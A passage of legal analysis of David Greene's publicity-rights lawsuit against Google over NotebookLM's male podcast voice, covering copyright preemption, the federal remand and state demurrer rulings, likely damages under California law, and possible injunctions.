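Greene's lawyers anticipated this defence and argue that he is suing over the use of his persona to market and sell an AI product, not over its inclusion in a work about matters of public interest. This argument answers the defence well for promotional videos and the Spotify podcast, which was about people's listening habits, but less fully for recordings that users make. The two NotebookLM recordings that Greene filed as exhibits summarise discussions of Donald Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" and a Canadian election, and Google could fairly call both of them accounts of public affairs.

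I still think Greene has the better argument. Google chose the default voice before it knew what any user would upload, and the same host will discuss an election, a chemistry textbook or a blank page. It would be strange if the voice were lawful for some documents and unlawful for others.

The exemption applies only to section 3344, but the First Amendment limits both claims. Noonan wrote that using a person's identity is immune if the purpose is "informative or cultural", but not if the use merely exploits the person. Samsung argued that its robot was a parody, but Goodwin replied that the joke was secondary to the message "buy Samsung VCRs".

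An Audio Overview is more expressive than either advertisement because it can explain a scientific paper or a war. California's Supreme Court set out a test for expressive works in 2001, in a case about drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts. A work gets protection if it adds enough creative material to be more than a celebrity's likeness. Google could argue that each podcast has a new script on a new subject and contains nothing about Greene.

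A state appeals court rejected a comparable free-speech defence in 2011, when the band No Doubt sued the game company Activision over digital versions of its members. Players could make them perform songs that the band had never agreed to. The court held that the game was not transformative in the relevant sense, because the realistic figures still performed music, which was what had made the band famous. If the male host voice is a faithful copy of Greene's, Google is likewise using it to do his job of talking people through the news. Google's better answer is that the voice was never Greene's, but a free-speech defence would not help a jury decide whether that is true.

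## Copyright, state law and the rulings so far

Google's first defence in court was that the federal Copyright Act preempted, or displaced, all four of Greene's claims.

If that argument had worked, Greene would have had little left to claim, because copyright doesn't protect a voice or stop anyone from imitating a recording. In Midler's case, Judge Noonan quoted a congressional report that "[m]ere imitation of a recorded performance would not constitute a copyright infringement", however exact the imitation. A claim over the use of recordings as training data would belong to whoever owns them, and Greene doesn't claim in his complaint to own any. Google could also have defended the training as fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

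### How a defence became a question of which court

A defendant usually can't move a case to federal court just because it has a federal defence. Under the "well-pleaded complaint rule", judges look at the plaintiff's claims, and Greene brought four under California law. So Google would ordinarily have had to argue preemption in state court in Santa Clara County.

Google relied on an exception called complete preemption, under which federal law governs a field so completely that any state-law claim within it counts as a federal claim from the start. Only federal courts can hear copyright claims, so the state court could not hear Greene's claims if they were in substance copyright claims. Google added in its notice of removal that preemption of a single claim would be enough to move the case to federal court, since a federal court can also decide state-law claims from the same dispute.

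Courts have not settled whether the Copyright Act completely preempts state-law claims. *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Motion to Remand* (2026) quoted a Nevada federal court's remark that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit had addressed the question, and that the Supreme Court had applied complete preemption to only three statutes. But a judge in Breyer's district held in 2001 that the Act completely preempts claims within its scope, and Greene did not press the point. The two sides argued over whether his claims were within that scope.

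Federal court also suited Google because its test for complaints is stricter. Federal judges dismiss complaints whose alleged facts don't make a claim plausible, while California judges generally require less at this stage. Greene had little evidence about training or intent, so the federal test might have ended his case early. Breyer gave Google until at least 30 March to respond to the complaint, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Google had already filed its motion to dismiss when Greene asked for a remand on 29 April.

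### Two readings of one complaint

Google read every claim as concerning the unauthorised "reproduction, performance, display, and distribution" of recordings of Greene's voice. Those words closely follow section 106 of the Copyright Act, which lists a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Law360's *Greene v. Google LLC et al* (2026) shows that the federal court's docket labels the case "Copyright", but that label is a filing category, not a judge's finding.

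Google didn't have to invent the copyright language. Greene begins his complaint by accusing the company of "deliberate acts of theft" and says in the next sentence that it trained NotebookLM on stolen copies. His lawyers replied that Google had picked six sentences out of a long complaint and ignored dozens of paragraphs about his voice and identity. The two sides disagreed about these phrases in particular:

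| Words in the complaint | Google's reading | Greene's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Google "downloaded, copied, and/or otherwise imitated" his voice | Google made copies of recordings | "Copied" means much the same as "imitated" |
| NotebookLM is "a competing product derived from his works" | Google made something new out of copyrighted programmes | The phrase explains how Google took his identity |
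| "Creative expression" and "show formats" | These are the contents of his programmes | These are parts of his public persona |
| "Deletion of data acquired from or related to Mr. Greene" | This is a remedy for copying | Section 3344 lets a court order a company to remove a voice |

Greene's reading of "copied" is reasonable, because the complaint puts the word next to "imitated". His reading of "show formats" is much less convincing. A producer designs a programme's format and another presenter can take it over, so it is hard to see the format as part of Greene's person. If he sued only over formats, Google's copyright argument would be much stronger.

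Greene's general answer was that the complaint describes recordings and training to explain how Google imitated him, and that the harm came from the commercial use of his identity. His lawyers had told Google's lawyers several times that he was not bringing a copyright claim and had offered to put this in a formal agreement, but Google did not accept.

### The two-part test

To decide whether the Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim, courts in the Ninth Circuit ask about both its subject matter and the rights it asserts. Google had to show that:

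- the claim concerns the kind of thing copyright covers, which the Act defines as "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression"; and
- the state-law right is equivalent to one of the exclusive rights in section 106, such as the right to reproduce or distribute a work.

The subject-matter part covers more than copyright protects. Nobody owns the facts in a recorded interview, for example, but they are part of a recorded work, so the Act may still displace a state-law claim against someone for copying them. Noonan's often-quoted remark that "a voice is not copyrightable" therefore doesn't fully settle whether a voice falls outside this part. That also depends on whether a voice is part of a fixed work in the way that facts in an interview are.

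Under the equivalent-rights part, a state-law claim survives if it requires an "extra element" that changes its nature. If a station sues someone for selling pirated episodes of a programme, calling this unfair competition doesn't add such an element, because the complaint is still about copying. But if the station says that the seller tricked listeners into thinking it had endorsed his own programme, it has to prove deception, which copyright doesn't require.

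Greene argued that each of his claims has such an element. Both publicity claims require taking someone's identity, the unfair-competition claim depends on deception, and the unjust-enrichment claim concerns the commercial value of his persona. But an extra element doesn't always prevent preemption. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the "commercial use" required by section 3344 did not change the nature of a claim that was really about copying a song.

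### Surfers, samples and films

The earlier cases are easier to reconcile by looking at what the defendant was selling. In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), the clothing company bought a photograph of some surfers from the photographer, who owned the copyright, and printed it in its catalogue without asking the surfers. Their claims survived because they objected to the use of their names and likenesses to sell clothes, and names and likenesses, unlike the photograph, cannot be copyrighted.

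*Maloney v. T3Media* (2017) also involved photographs of athletes, but T3Media distributed the photographs themselves for people's personal use, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright displaced the athletes' claims. Greene took from *Maloney* the rule that the Act doesn't displace a publicity claim aimed at the use of someone's likeness rather than the distribution of a copyrighted work.

Google tried to distinguish *Downing* from Greene's case by pointing out that Abercrombie had named the surfers and offered a shirt like theirs for sale as part of an advertising campaign. Greene answered that Google had used his voice to sell NotebookLM, and that section 3344 protects a voice just as it protects a name. This is a fair answer to the copyright argument. It does less to explain how customers would know whose voice they were hearing, but that weakness affects the publicity claims themselves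 rather than the copyright question.

*Laws* was the best precedent for Google because it involved a voice. The singer Debra Laws had given her record company exclusive rights in her recording of "Very Special". More than twenty years later, Sony got a licence to use a sample of it in a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws sued over the use of her voice, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright displaced her claims because "the entirety of the allegedly misappropriated vocal performance" was in the recording. Google quoted this passage against Greene.

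It also relied on *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), in which a California appeals court stopped actors from using section 3344 to block distribution of a film they had performed in. Four years later, in *KNB Enterprises v. Matthews*, another panel of that court limited *Fleet* to its unusual facts and allowed claims over photographs that the defendant had displayed without permission.

Greene (2026) read *Laws* and *Fleet* too narrowly in *Plaintiff David L. Greene's Reply in Support of Motion to Remand*, arguing that they apply when a performer tries to stop the holder of a valid copyright from using it. In *Jules Jordan Video v. 144942 Canada* (2010), a performer sued companies that he accused of copying and selling his DVDs without permission, and the Ninth Circuit still held that copyright displaced his publicity claim. The court looked at his complaint about the unauthorised reproduction of his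 films, not at whether the defendants had a licence.

Google said that *Jules Jordan* had also disavowed *KNB*. Greene's lawyers replied that a federal court can't disavow a binding decision of a California appeals court. But how far the Copyright Act reaches is a question of federal law, so the reply is weaker here than it would be on a point of California law. They made a better argument elsewhere in the same brief, that a performer can't use publicity law to stop the distribution of a copyrighted work, whoever distributes it. This rule fits *Jules Jordan* and doesn't bar Greene's claims, because he doesn't allege that NotebookLM distributes episodes of "Morning Edition".

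Neither side had a precedent in which software learned from recordings and then produced new speech. The closest case on procedure was probably No Doubt's lawsuit against Activision. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that the Copyright Act did not completely preempt the band's claims, and a state appeals court later considered Activision's free-speech defence. Greene's lawyers said that none of the five preemption cases in Google's notice of removal discussed publicity rights. Two were disputes with former employees or contractors who had helped to develop the works, and in the other three the plaintiffs had licensed, registered or negotiated over their works.

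### Breyer's order

Breyer granted the remand on 23 July 2026 without oral argument. He began with a presumption in Greene's favour, because a defendant who removes a case to federal court must prove that it belongs there, and the judge resolves any ambiguity by sending it back to state court. It was therefore not enough for Google to show that the complaint could be read as supporting federal jurisdiction.

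Breyer's order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument in Google's brief that the case was essentially about copying recordings to make a competing product. Google had focused on what went into NotebookLM, he wrote, but Greene's claims "are fundamentally about the program's outputs". He found that each of the four claims rested on the use or imitation of Greene's voice, likeness or identity, and that the alleged copying was only a means of doing this.

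Greene might also have sued for copyright infringement, but that did not matter either, because a plaintiff may choose his claims in order to stay out of federal court. Breyer cited a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on this point.

Turning to *Laws*, he reasoned that a recording can fix a particular vocal performance but not a voice, so no recording contains the "entirety" of a voice. In *Laws* and *Fleet*, everything the plaintiffs objected to was already on the record or the film. Greene objects to a male host that sounds like him, and when that host explains somebody's chemistry notes, it speaks sentences Greene has never recorded.

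The distinction would be harder to apply if NotebookLM sometimes replayed pieces of Greene's broadcasts. Generative models can memorise parts of their training data, and Google argued that Greene had alleged this about NotebookLM. Greene conceded that NotebookLM "may contain some memorized snippets of actual recordings". His lawyers said that such snippets were probably too uncreative for copyright and, even if they weren't, were no different from the photograph in *Downing*. The first argument is weak because the subject-matter part of the test doesn't depend on whether a particular snippet has copyright protection. Breyer did not discuss memorisation, and didn't need to, because he read the complaint as being about a substantially similar voice rather than reproduced recordings.

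Google also argued that the case was nothing like Midler's, in which a person did the imitating. Breyer disagreed because, in his view, Midler's case concerns the imitation of voices generally, regardless of who or what performs it.

The order passes quickly over a real difference between the two cases. Ula Hedwig only had to listen to Midler's record, whereas training a speech model involves copying recordings. But this difference doesn't save Google's argument. The copying might give the owner of the recordings a separate copyright claim, but it is hard to see why that should take away the speaker's claim to his own voice. Otherwise a company could escape liability for an imitation by making unauthorised copies along the way. Greene's lawyers made this point at the end of their reply, complaining that in Google's world "two wrongs make a right".

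Mealey's *Federal Judge Remands To State Court Journalist’s Claim Google Copied Voice* (2026) described the lawsuit as being over an AI product that mimicked the cadence of Greene's voice. Whether the likeness lies in his cadence or his timbre makes little difference to preemption, since a general way of speaking is no more fixed in a recording than a voice is. It could matter a great deal for liability, though, because Tom Waits could recover for the imitation of his voice but not of his style, and Breyer's order doesn't help Greene with that problem.

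### The footnote about copying

Breyer let the unfair-competition claim proceed because it mainly alleged that Google had imitated Greene's voice without telling the public. The claim also incorporated the rest of Greene's complaint, including the allegations about stolen copies. Breyer wrote that the Copyright Act would preempt the claim to the extent that Greene meant copying is itself unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

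Greene had defended the claim in similar terms. He objects to Google's statements about training on "publicly available" data because, he says, they omitted that the company had engineered the host to sound like him. If Google did not do this, it had no such fact to disclose, so the claim depends on the same disputed fact as the others.

The footnote matters most if the pretraining data included Greene's broadcasts but they did not shape the host's voice. Greene could then prove that Google copied his recordings but would struggle to show that the product uses his voice. Federal copyright law would probably preempt a state-law claim over the copying alone, and a copyright claim would belong to the owner of the recordings, which could leave Greene with no claim.

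### What Breyer left open

Breyer did not consider whether the rights were equivalent, because Google had already failed on subject matter. He would probably have ruled the same way on equivalence, since the Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Downing* that rights in something copyright doesn't cover can't be equivalent to a copyright owner's rights. A plaintiff who wins on subject matter therefore tends to win on equivalence too.

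Breyer also left Google's motion to dismiss undecided, so he made no finding on whether Greene's voice is distinctive, whether anyone imitated it or whether a synthetic copy counts as his "voice" under section 3344. When he called the claims "just like those in Midler", he was comparing Greene's allegations with Midler's to decide which court should hear the case.

Boies Schiller Flexner call the order an "early victory", and it was an important one. Federal law generally doesn't allow appeals against this kind of remand, so Google could not ask the Ninth Circuit to overturn it. But the order settled only jurisdiction. Google could still raise ordinary preemption as a defence in state court, where the judge would not have to agree with Breyer. It had little reason for optimism there, because California trial judges must follow published decisions of the state's appeals courts, including *KNB*.

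### Awkward positions on both sides

Google's spokesperson told the press in February that the male host's voice came from a paid actor, but the company's lawyers told a federal court in March that the whole case was about copied recordings of Greene. In response, Greene quoted the press statement and said Google had "conceded that copyright is not at issue".

A court deciding on removal looks mainly at what the plaintiff alleges, so a defendant can say that an allegation is about copying while denying that any copying took place. Google's notice expressly admits nothing and reserves every defence. Its position is still awkward, because Google was asking the court to treat Greene's recordings as central to the case, and they are irrelevant if the voice really came from an actor who had nothing to do with him.

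Greene's lawyers also overstated what Google's use of an actor proves. They wrote in their reply that Google's admission that it hired one made this "an open-and-shut Midler identity case". But Ford's agency had told its singer to sound like Midler, whereas Google has said only that it hired a professional actor. If nobody chose or directed him to sound like Greene, the fact that the voice came from an actor is a defence for Google.

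Greene's lawyers also came to put much less emphasis on the claim that Google trained NotebookLM on stolen recordings. The complaint says that Greene's voice would not be in the podcasts "without having been in the training data in the first place". By May, his lawyers were writing that "[m]aybe" Google had used potentially copyrightable recordings to create or train NotebookLM, and that it was "not relevant" whether Google had hired a soundalike. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, and Greene had done so from the beginning by alleging that Google imitated him by whatever technical means.

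The wording mattered enough that the two sides argued over a letter. In it, Greene's lawyers had asked for early discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, to establish whether Google had designed NotebookLM to sound like him. Google told the court that, according to the letter, discovery would also confirm whether it had "infringed his copyright". Greene's lawyers called the quotation misleading and out of context, but they had written "such infringement is willful" in the complaint, which made this sort of argument easy for Google.

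Greene's lawyers then accused Google of contradicting positions it had taken in other lawsuits. In one case about generative AI, Google had argued that plaintiffs can't establish infringement simply by alleging that a model is a copy of the works it learned from. Greene's lawyers asked Breyer to apply judicial estoppel, a doctrine that can stop a party from winning with one position and then taking the opposite one. Breyer declined because they had first raised the point in their reply and no court had accepted the earlier positions they cited.

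The same doctrine could now limit Greene's claims. He won the remand by persuading Breyer that training was only a means to an end. If he later asks the state court for compensation because Google copied his broadcasts, regardless of how the host sounds, Google will quote his briefs against him. It could also try to move the case to federal court again if he amended his complaint to make copying the basis of a claim. Greene can still use evidence of training to show that the voice is his and that Google knew it, but he can't easily treat the training itself as a wrong.

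### The demurrer

After the case returned to Santa Clara County, Google filed a demurrer raising the question Breyer had left unanswered. Its earlier federal motion to dismiss gives some idea of the likely arguments. According to Greene, Google cited *Fleet* on preemption in that motion, along with several cases about software and websites. One was *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law preempted state-law claims over how Google displayed other companies' websites. Greene responded that none of the software and website cases involved anyone's identity.

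Google had also cited *Young v. Greystar Real Estate Partners* (2019), in which a federal judge dismissed a section 3344 claim because the plaintiff had not pleaded enough facts. That case involved a single photograph in which nobody could identify her by sight. Google was presumably arguing that nobody can identify Greene from the male host voice alone. Greene replied that he had described a recognisable voice that NotebookLM generates repeatedly, as well as listeners who recognised it. This is a strong reply at the pleading stage, because deciding whether those listeners are typical requires evidence.

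The state judge overruled the demurrer in October, as Coats reported. A judge can uphold a demurrer to one claim and overrule it on the rest, so each claim has to be adequate by itself. These are the main allegations that Greene could rely on:

| Claim | What Greene alleges | What he would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3344 | Google knowingly used his voice in NotebookLM and its advertising | That the voice is legally his, and that Google knew |
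| Common-law right of publicity | Google deliberately imitated a distinctive, widely known voice | That people know the voice, and that somebody at Google meant to copy it |
| Unfair competition | Google hid the fact that it had engineered the host to imitate him | That it engineered an imitation, and that its silence was misleading or unfair |
| Unjust enrichment | Google kept the profits from his voice and persona | That it received a benefit from him which it should not keep |

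The demurrer tested only the allegations in the middle column, which the judge had to take as true. A defendant can't defeat a complaint on demurrer by offering its own version of events, so Google's best evidence could not help it at this stage. Even if Google had an audition tape proving that the actor had always sounded like this, the judge could not have weighed it.

Greene has therefore won both rulings under rules that favoured him. Neither rule will help him at trial, where he has to persuade a jury that his account is more likely than Google's.

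### What happens next

A defendant that loses a demurrer in California has ten days to file an answer unless the judge sets a different deadline. If the plaintiff has not sworn to the truth of the complaint, the defendant can respond with a general denial, a short statement that it disputes everything, and then list its defences. Google could file such an answer without naming the actor or explaining how it built the voice.

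Discovery should reveal more, because Greene can demand documents, send written questions and have his lawyers question Google's employees under oath. Google can do the same to him, and would probably ask about his earnings, his earlier licensing deals and how he found the people who say they recognised him. Google will no doubt want a court order to keep its training data and the actor's identity confidential, so the public may not see the most useful evidence for some time, if at all.

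Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if there is no real dispute about the facts that decide it. If the records show that Google's engineers built the host entirely from the actor's recordings, Google could seek judgment on the section 3344 claim, relying on Noonan's view that an imitator's voice is the imitator's own. To defeat the common-law claim as well, Google would need to show that Greene has no evidence that anyone there was trying to imitate his voice. An ambiguous email about the kind of host the team wanted might be enough for that question to go to a jury.

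With discovery and probably a motion for summary judgment still to come, a jury trial is likely to be at least a year away.

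## What Greene could win

Even if Greene wins at trial, he is very unlikely to get the sum his complaint implies. He asks for statutory damages for every podcast generated with the male host voice, which could come to more than a billion dollars, but a California appeals court rejected multiplying statutory damages in this way in 2008. He could more realistically win compensation for harm he can prove, any of Google's profits he can trace to the voice, perhaps punitive damages, and an order that Google stop using the voice.

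### The harm he alleges

The simplest loss Greene alleges is the licence fee Google never paid him. The best evidence of its size would be his own past deals, followed by those of comparable broadcasters. However, he says in the complaint that "with rare exception" he keeps his likeness for entertainment projects and businesses he is personally involved in. He therefore has few past fees to cite, although he could argue that scarcity makes his voice more valuable.

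To prove that the association with NotebookLM makes his voice harder to license, Greene would need to show that a company considered him and declined for that reason, or at least that his offers dropped after September 2024. The complaint doesn't name such a company.

Greene also argues that podcasts in his voice compete with his own. Download figures and advertising income could show whether his audience has shrunk, but NotebookLM would compete with podcasters whatever its hosts sounded like. If someone listens to a summary of their lecture notes instead of "Left, Right & Center", Greene loses a listener, but he can blame the imitation only if that person chose the summary because of the voice.

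A survey could show how many people, like Mike Pesca, wrongly think Greene lent his voice to Google. Greene would then have to show that this false association hurt his reputation or caused him distress. His account to the Post of his shock at hearing the voice is better evidence of distress than the complaint, which deals mostly with business losses.

The claim about delayed projects looks weakest. Greene says that investigating Google took time and money away from two shows, "Sports in America" and "David Greene is Obsessed". Production schedules and emails with the producers could confirm the delay, but he would also need to show what it cost him. Google would probably reply that time spent preparing a lawsuit is part of suing, not harm caused by the voice.

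### What section 3344 pays

Under section 3344 of the California Civil Code, a successful plaintiff can recover:

- $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater;
- any profits attributable to the use that the actual damages don't already cover;
- punitive damages, which are optional; and
- legal fees and costs, which go to whichever side wins.

The fee rule is a serious risk for Greene. If Google defeats the statutory claim, he could owe part of its legal bill for a case that has already been through two courts.

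The rule can also help a plaintiff considerably. California Attorney's Fees, a legal blog, describes an orthopaedic surgeon who sued a company for using his name after it stopped paying him royalties. He won $616,043 in damages, $1,220,000 in profits, the statutory $750 and $320,000 in fees. The trial judge took away the profits, but an appeals court restored them. Unlike the surgeon, who had a history of royalties with the company, Greene never agreed a price with Google.

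Greene's common-law claim has no $750 minimum and no automatic award of attorney's fees. He could recover for the harm he proves, and could get punitive damages if he shows malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If the voice came from an actor Google chose to imitate him, the common-law claim would be his stronger one, so he could win the case and still have to pay his own lawyers.

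The other two claims probably add little. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff recover money or property the defendant took from him, but not damages, and Google didn't take any money from Greene. An unjust enrichment claim would largely cover the same profits as section 3344.

### A million podcasts and one payment of $750

Greene asks for statutory damages "per generated podcast". At $750 each, one million podcasts would cost Google $750 million, and he alleges that users have made millions of them.

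William Miller tried the same calculation on a smaller scale. He worked for Collectors Universe, a company that sold and authenticated collectibles. It printed about 50,000 certificates of authenticity listing him as one of six experts, although he said he had never authenticated anything for its autograph service. A jury found that the company had used his name without consent on 14,060 certificates. At $750 each, that came to $10,545,000.

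In *Miller v. Collectors Universe, Inc.* (2008), Justice Ikola of the California Court of Appeal allowed only a single award of $750. He thought the wording of section 3344 could support either side, so he looked at why the Legislature had created a minimum award. The Legislature set the minimum at $300 in 1971 to help people who were not celebrities. Their names had no market value, so they often couldn't prove a financial loss even when the misuse upset them.

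Ikola then asked whether each certificate gave Miller a new claim. In California, the number of claims depends mainly on the plaintiff's injury, not on how many acts caused it. The company had issued all the certificates under one plan, and Miller's worry about his reputation and legal liability began when it knowingly issued the first. The number of certificates could affect his actual or punitive damages, but it did not multiply the statutory minimum.

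Miller relied on the multiplication. After a trial judge accepted it, he dropped his common-law claim and his request for punitive damages, and offered no evidence of actual damage. The appeals court let him choose between a new trial and $14,810, which was the $750 plus the company's $14,060 in profits. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

Greene can't avoid this precedent just by pointing out that every podcast is different, because each certificate also went to a different customer and concerned a different item. Ikola therefore did not rely on the "single-publication rule", which treats a whole edition of a newspaper as one publication, but he still found only one claim.

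A better argument would be that each podcast makes the voice say something new. A podcast promoting a conspiracy theory could distress Greene in a way that a summary of chemistry notes would not. But he will never hear most of these podcasts, and Miller could have worried in the same way about each item he appeared to have vouched for. A sympathetic judge might count the original launch, the Spotify partnership and any decision to rebuild the voice in 2025 as three separate wrongs, but the total would still be only $2,250.

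Greene's fame also works against him here. Ikola wrote that a plaintiff whose name has commercial value should prove actual damages. To win under the common law, Greene has to persuade a jury that his voice is widely known, but doing so makes him less like the people the minimum was meant to protect.

Some federal courts have awarded more. One awarded $750 for each of 101 photographs, but Ikola gave that case little weight because the defendant had not contested it. Another awarded $10,500, fourteen times the minimum, to a plaintiff who had proved neither actual damages nor attributable profits, according to a later filing in that case on the legal database Justia. Neither decision binds the judge in Santa Clara County, who must follow *Miller* unless Greene can distinguish it.

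### What Midler and Waits received

The older soundalike cases give a better idea of what a jury might award. Bette Midler won $400,000 in 1989, after the Ninth Circuit sent her case back for trial. Tom Waits won $375,000 in compensation for the imitation of his voice, plus $2 million in punitive damages. Judge Boochever's opinion divides Waits's award into parts that correspond fairly well to Greene's allegations.

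| Part of Waits's award | Amount | What Greene alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of his services | $100,000 | An unpaid licence fee |
| Injury to his peace, happiness and feelings | $200,000 | Little in the complaint, though he has described his distress to the press |
| Injury to his goodwill, professional standing and future publicity value | $75,000 | A false association that makes his voice harder to license |
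| Punitive damages | $2,000,000 | Deliberate and knowing imitation |

The jury also awarded Waits $100,000 under a federal law against false endorsement, but the Ninth Circuit threw out that award because his other damages already covered the same loss.

Consumer prices have risen about two and a half times since then, so Waits's $2,375,000 would be worth roughly $6 million today. Greene could ask for a larger fee than Waits because Google has used the disputed voice for years rather than in one radio commercial. But Waits's distress was especially easy to believe because he had publicly refused to advertise anything.

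Most of Waits's money came from punitive damages. Frito-Lay knew that its singer sounded like Waits, heard about the legal risk and went ahead. Greene doesn't yet have comparable evidence against Google. A message showing that somebody at Google had discussed the resemblance to Greene and the legal risk would make a large award much more likely. Google's decision to keep the voice after he complained is weaker evidence, because the company may sincerely believe that the voice belongs to its actor.

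### What a licence might have cost

Greene cites Speechify as evidence that AI companies pay for voices. The company, which turns text into audio, licensed the voices of Gwyneth Paltrow, Snoop Dogg and the YouTuber MrBeast before making AI versions of them. Greene's complaint gives no prices. He says fees depend on a person's name and brand value, and on where and for how long a company will use the voice, and may be paid as a fixed sum, royalties or both. The deals therefore show that a market exists, but not what Greene would have earned in it.

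They also differ from his situation because Speechify's customers know whose voice they are choosing. Its founder, Cliff Weitzman, said that people come to the app because they already have a "strong relation with the creator" and want to support them. Google's host is anonymous, so a licence for it wouldn't include the right to advertise Greene's name. Greene could reply that a familiar voice builds trust even when listeners can't identify it, but he would need evidence, perhaps from an experiment with listeners.

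Google's payment to its anonymous actor would be another useful comparison. The Speechify contracts, if Greene could get them, would show what an AI company pays for a famous voice. A reasonable fee for Greene might fall between the two.

The number of podcasts could matter here even though it doesn't multiply the statutory minimum. If Greene persuaded a jury that he would have negotiated a royalty of one cent per podcast, for example, he would receive $10,000 for a million podcasts and $1 million for a hundred million.

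### One voice in a $19.99 subscription

To recover profits, Greene has to prove only the gross revenue attributable to the use of his voice. Google then has to prove which expenses to deduct. This rule favours Greene because Google has the accounts, but he still has to connect the revenue to the voice.

The complaint doesn't get close to doing this. It cites Alphabet's revenue of $90.23 billion for the first quarter of 2025 and Google's 270 million paid subscriptions, but these figures cover businesses such as search advertising and YouTube. NotebookLM is one part of the $19.99 subscription, Audio Overviews are one part of NotebookLM, and the male host is one of two voices in them.

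When Google announced NotebookLM's new name in July 2026, it reported that more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations were using the product (Woodward, 2026, *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*). These users may not all pay for the subscription.

An invented example shows how quickly the sum shrinks. Suppose a million people pay $19.99 a month for a year, or about $240 million in total. If NotebookLM accounts for 5% of the subscription's value, Audio Overviews for 30% of NotebookLM's, and the sound of the male host for 2% of theirs, the revenue attributable to the voice is:

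$240 million × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.02 = $72,000

If the voice accounted for 20% of the value of Audio Overviews instead of 2%, the figure would be $720,000 before Google deducted its expenses.

Expert witnesses would probably argue mostly over how much of the profit was due to the voice. They could give people the same podcast with different male hosts and ask what they would pay for each version. If people liked another pleasant baritone just as much, very little of the profit would be due to the disputed voice. Google may have run similar tests when it chose the hosts.

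The Spotify partnership may be easier to value because it was a single project with a definite end. Any contract would show whether Spotify paid Google and for what, but the experts would still have to separate the male host's contribution from the rest of the podcast.

### Orders to stop using the voice

Greene also asks for a permanent injunction, a court order that would apply after he won. He could seek a preliminary injunction sooner, which would last until the court decides the case. To get one, he would generally have to show that he is likely to win and that money alone wouldn't repair the harm.

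An amendment to section 3344 could make such an order take effect quickly, because it gives a company two business days after receiving a removal order to comply, unless the judge sets a different deadline. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 683, became law on 10 October 2025, according to the news organisation CalMatters. It took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks before Greene sued.

The amendment changes less than it may seem to. *SB 683* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, notes that judges could already issue early orders in these cases. The First Amendment Coalition and the Motion Picture Association still opposed the bill, fearing that judges would suppress lawful speech before a trial. The committee answered that plaintiffs would have to meet the same tests as before.

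The deadline would probably apply to Google, although the official summary and the statute differ on which orders it covers. The summary, on CalMatters, refers to temporary orders granted without notice to the other side, which would be unusual in a case that both sides have been fighting for months. The statute refers to a provision that, according to the committee's analysis, covers preliminary injunctions granted after notice, and the statute's wording should prevail.

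Greene's main difficulty would be showing that he needs an urgent order. He learned of the voice in autumn 2024 and sued more than a year later. He can argue that his investigation took time and that each new podcast strengthens the false association, but a judge could reasonably ask why he can't wait for a trial.

### What Google would have to change

Greene wants Google to delete "data acquired from or related to" him and immediately stop offering every product that relies on that data. The two demands would require very different amounts of work.

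| Order | What Google would have to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using the male host voice | Substitute another voice prompt, or fine-tune the model on another speaker | Fairly easy |
| Remove promotional material | Take down or re-record its videos and demonstrations | Easy |
| Recall existing podcasts | Delete copies on its own servers | Impossible to complete, because users have downloaded copies |
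| Delete Greene's recordings | Find the files in its datasets and erase them | Easy if they carry labels, harder if they don't |
| Remove their influence from the model | Retrain without them if they were in the pretraining data | Slow and expensive |
| Withdraw every product that relies on his data | Identify and withdraw any product built on an affected model | Potentially enormous |

An order to replace one host's voice would do little damage to NotebookLM, because Google has many other voices. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, reports that Google's new speech model, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, offers more than 2,000 ready-made voices and can generate others from a written description. OpenAI withdrew its "Sky" voice in 2024 without a court order.

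An order to retrain is harder to justify. In a May 2026 brief, Greene's lawyers based the demand for deletion on section 3344's removal provision, but that provision concerns ending the "publication or distribution" of someone's voice. A recording stored in a training dataset isn't being published, and replacing the host would stop the imitation even if the recording stayed in the dataset. Greene could ask the judge to use broader powers, since section 3344 doesn't exclude other remedies. His case for retraining would be much stronger if the model kept producing his voice after Google changed the host.

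A court would also have to define what Google may not do. Engineers would understand a ban on using a specific voice file, but if the order only said not to imitate David Greene, they wouldn't know how similar a voice could be. A workable order might ban particular recordings and voice settings, forbid Google to use Greene's name or recordings when designing a host, and let him return to court if a new host sounds like him.

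Keverenge reports that Google's new model can reproduce a voice from a 30-second sample, but that Google already requires users to verify consent and adds a digital watermark. Greene alleges that Google had no filters to prevent imitations of him in Audio Overviews. The newer safeguards show that Google can build some protection against unauthorised copying, but they don't show that it copied Greene in 2024.

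### The default voice since the lawsuit

Greene said in January 2026 that the disputed voice was still the default. Google has since changed the product considerably but has not made clear whether it replaced this host.

Other voices had begun to appear before Greene sued. TestingCatalog's *Google tests new NotebookLM voices and audio formats Brief, Critique, Debate* reported additional male and female voices in tests of new Audio Overview formats. Android Authority (2025) reported in December that Google was planning British English voices for 2026. Google's current help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, describes a single-speaker "Brief", two-host formats, and options for choosing the language and length.

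Google began rolling out the new speech model to the product in September 2026, but the model could still use the old voice. Anyone with an Audio Overview saved from 2024 could check by comparing its male host with the one in a new overview of the same format and language. If Google has replaced the voice, Greene has less need for an injunction, but he can still seek damages and profits for the period when Google used it.

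## Other laws and lawsuits that protect a voice

Greene sued only under California law. Other people have used contract, copyright and privacy law against companies that make synthetic voices, and several legislatures have passed laws about digital copies. Most of these laws would help Greene only if Google used recordings of him. If the male host voice came from an actor, the common-law rule from Bette Midler's case would probably still be Greene's best hope.

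### Two voice actors against Lovo

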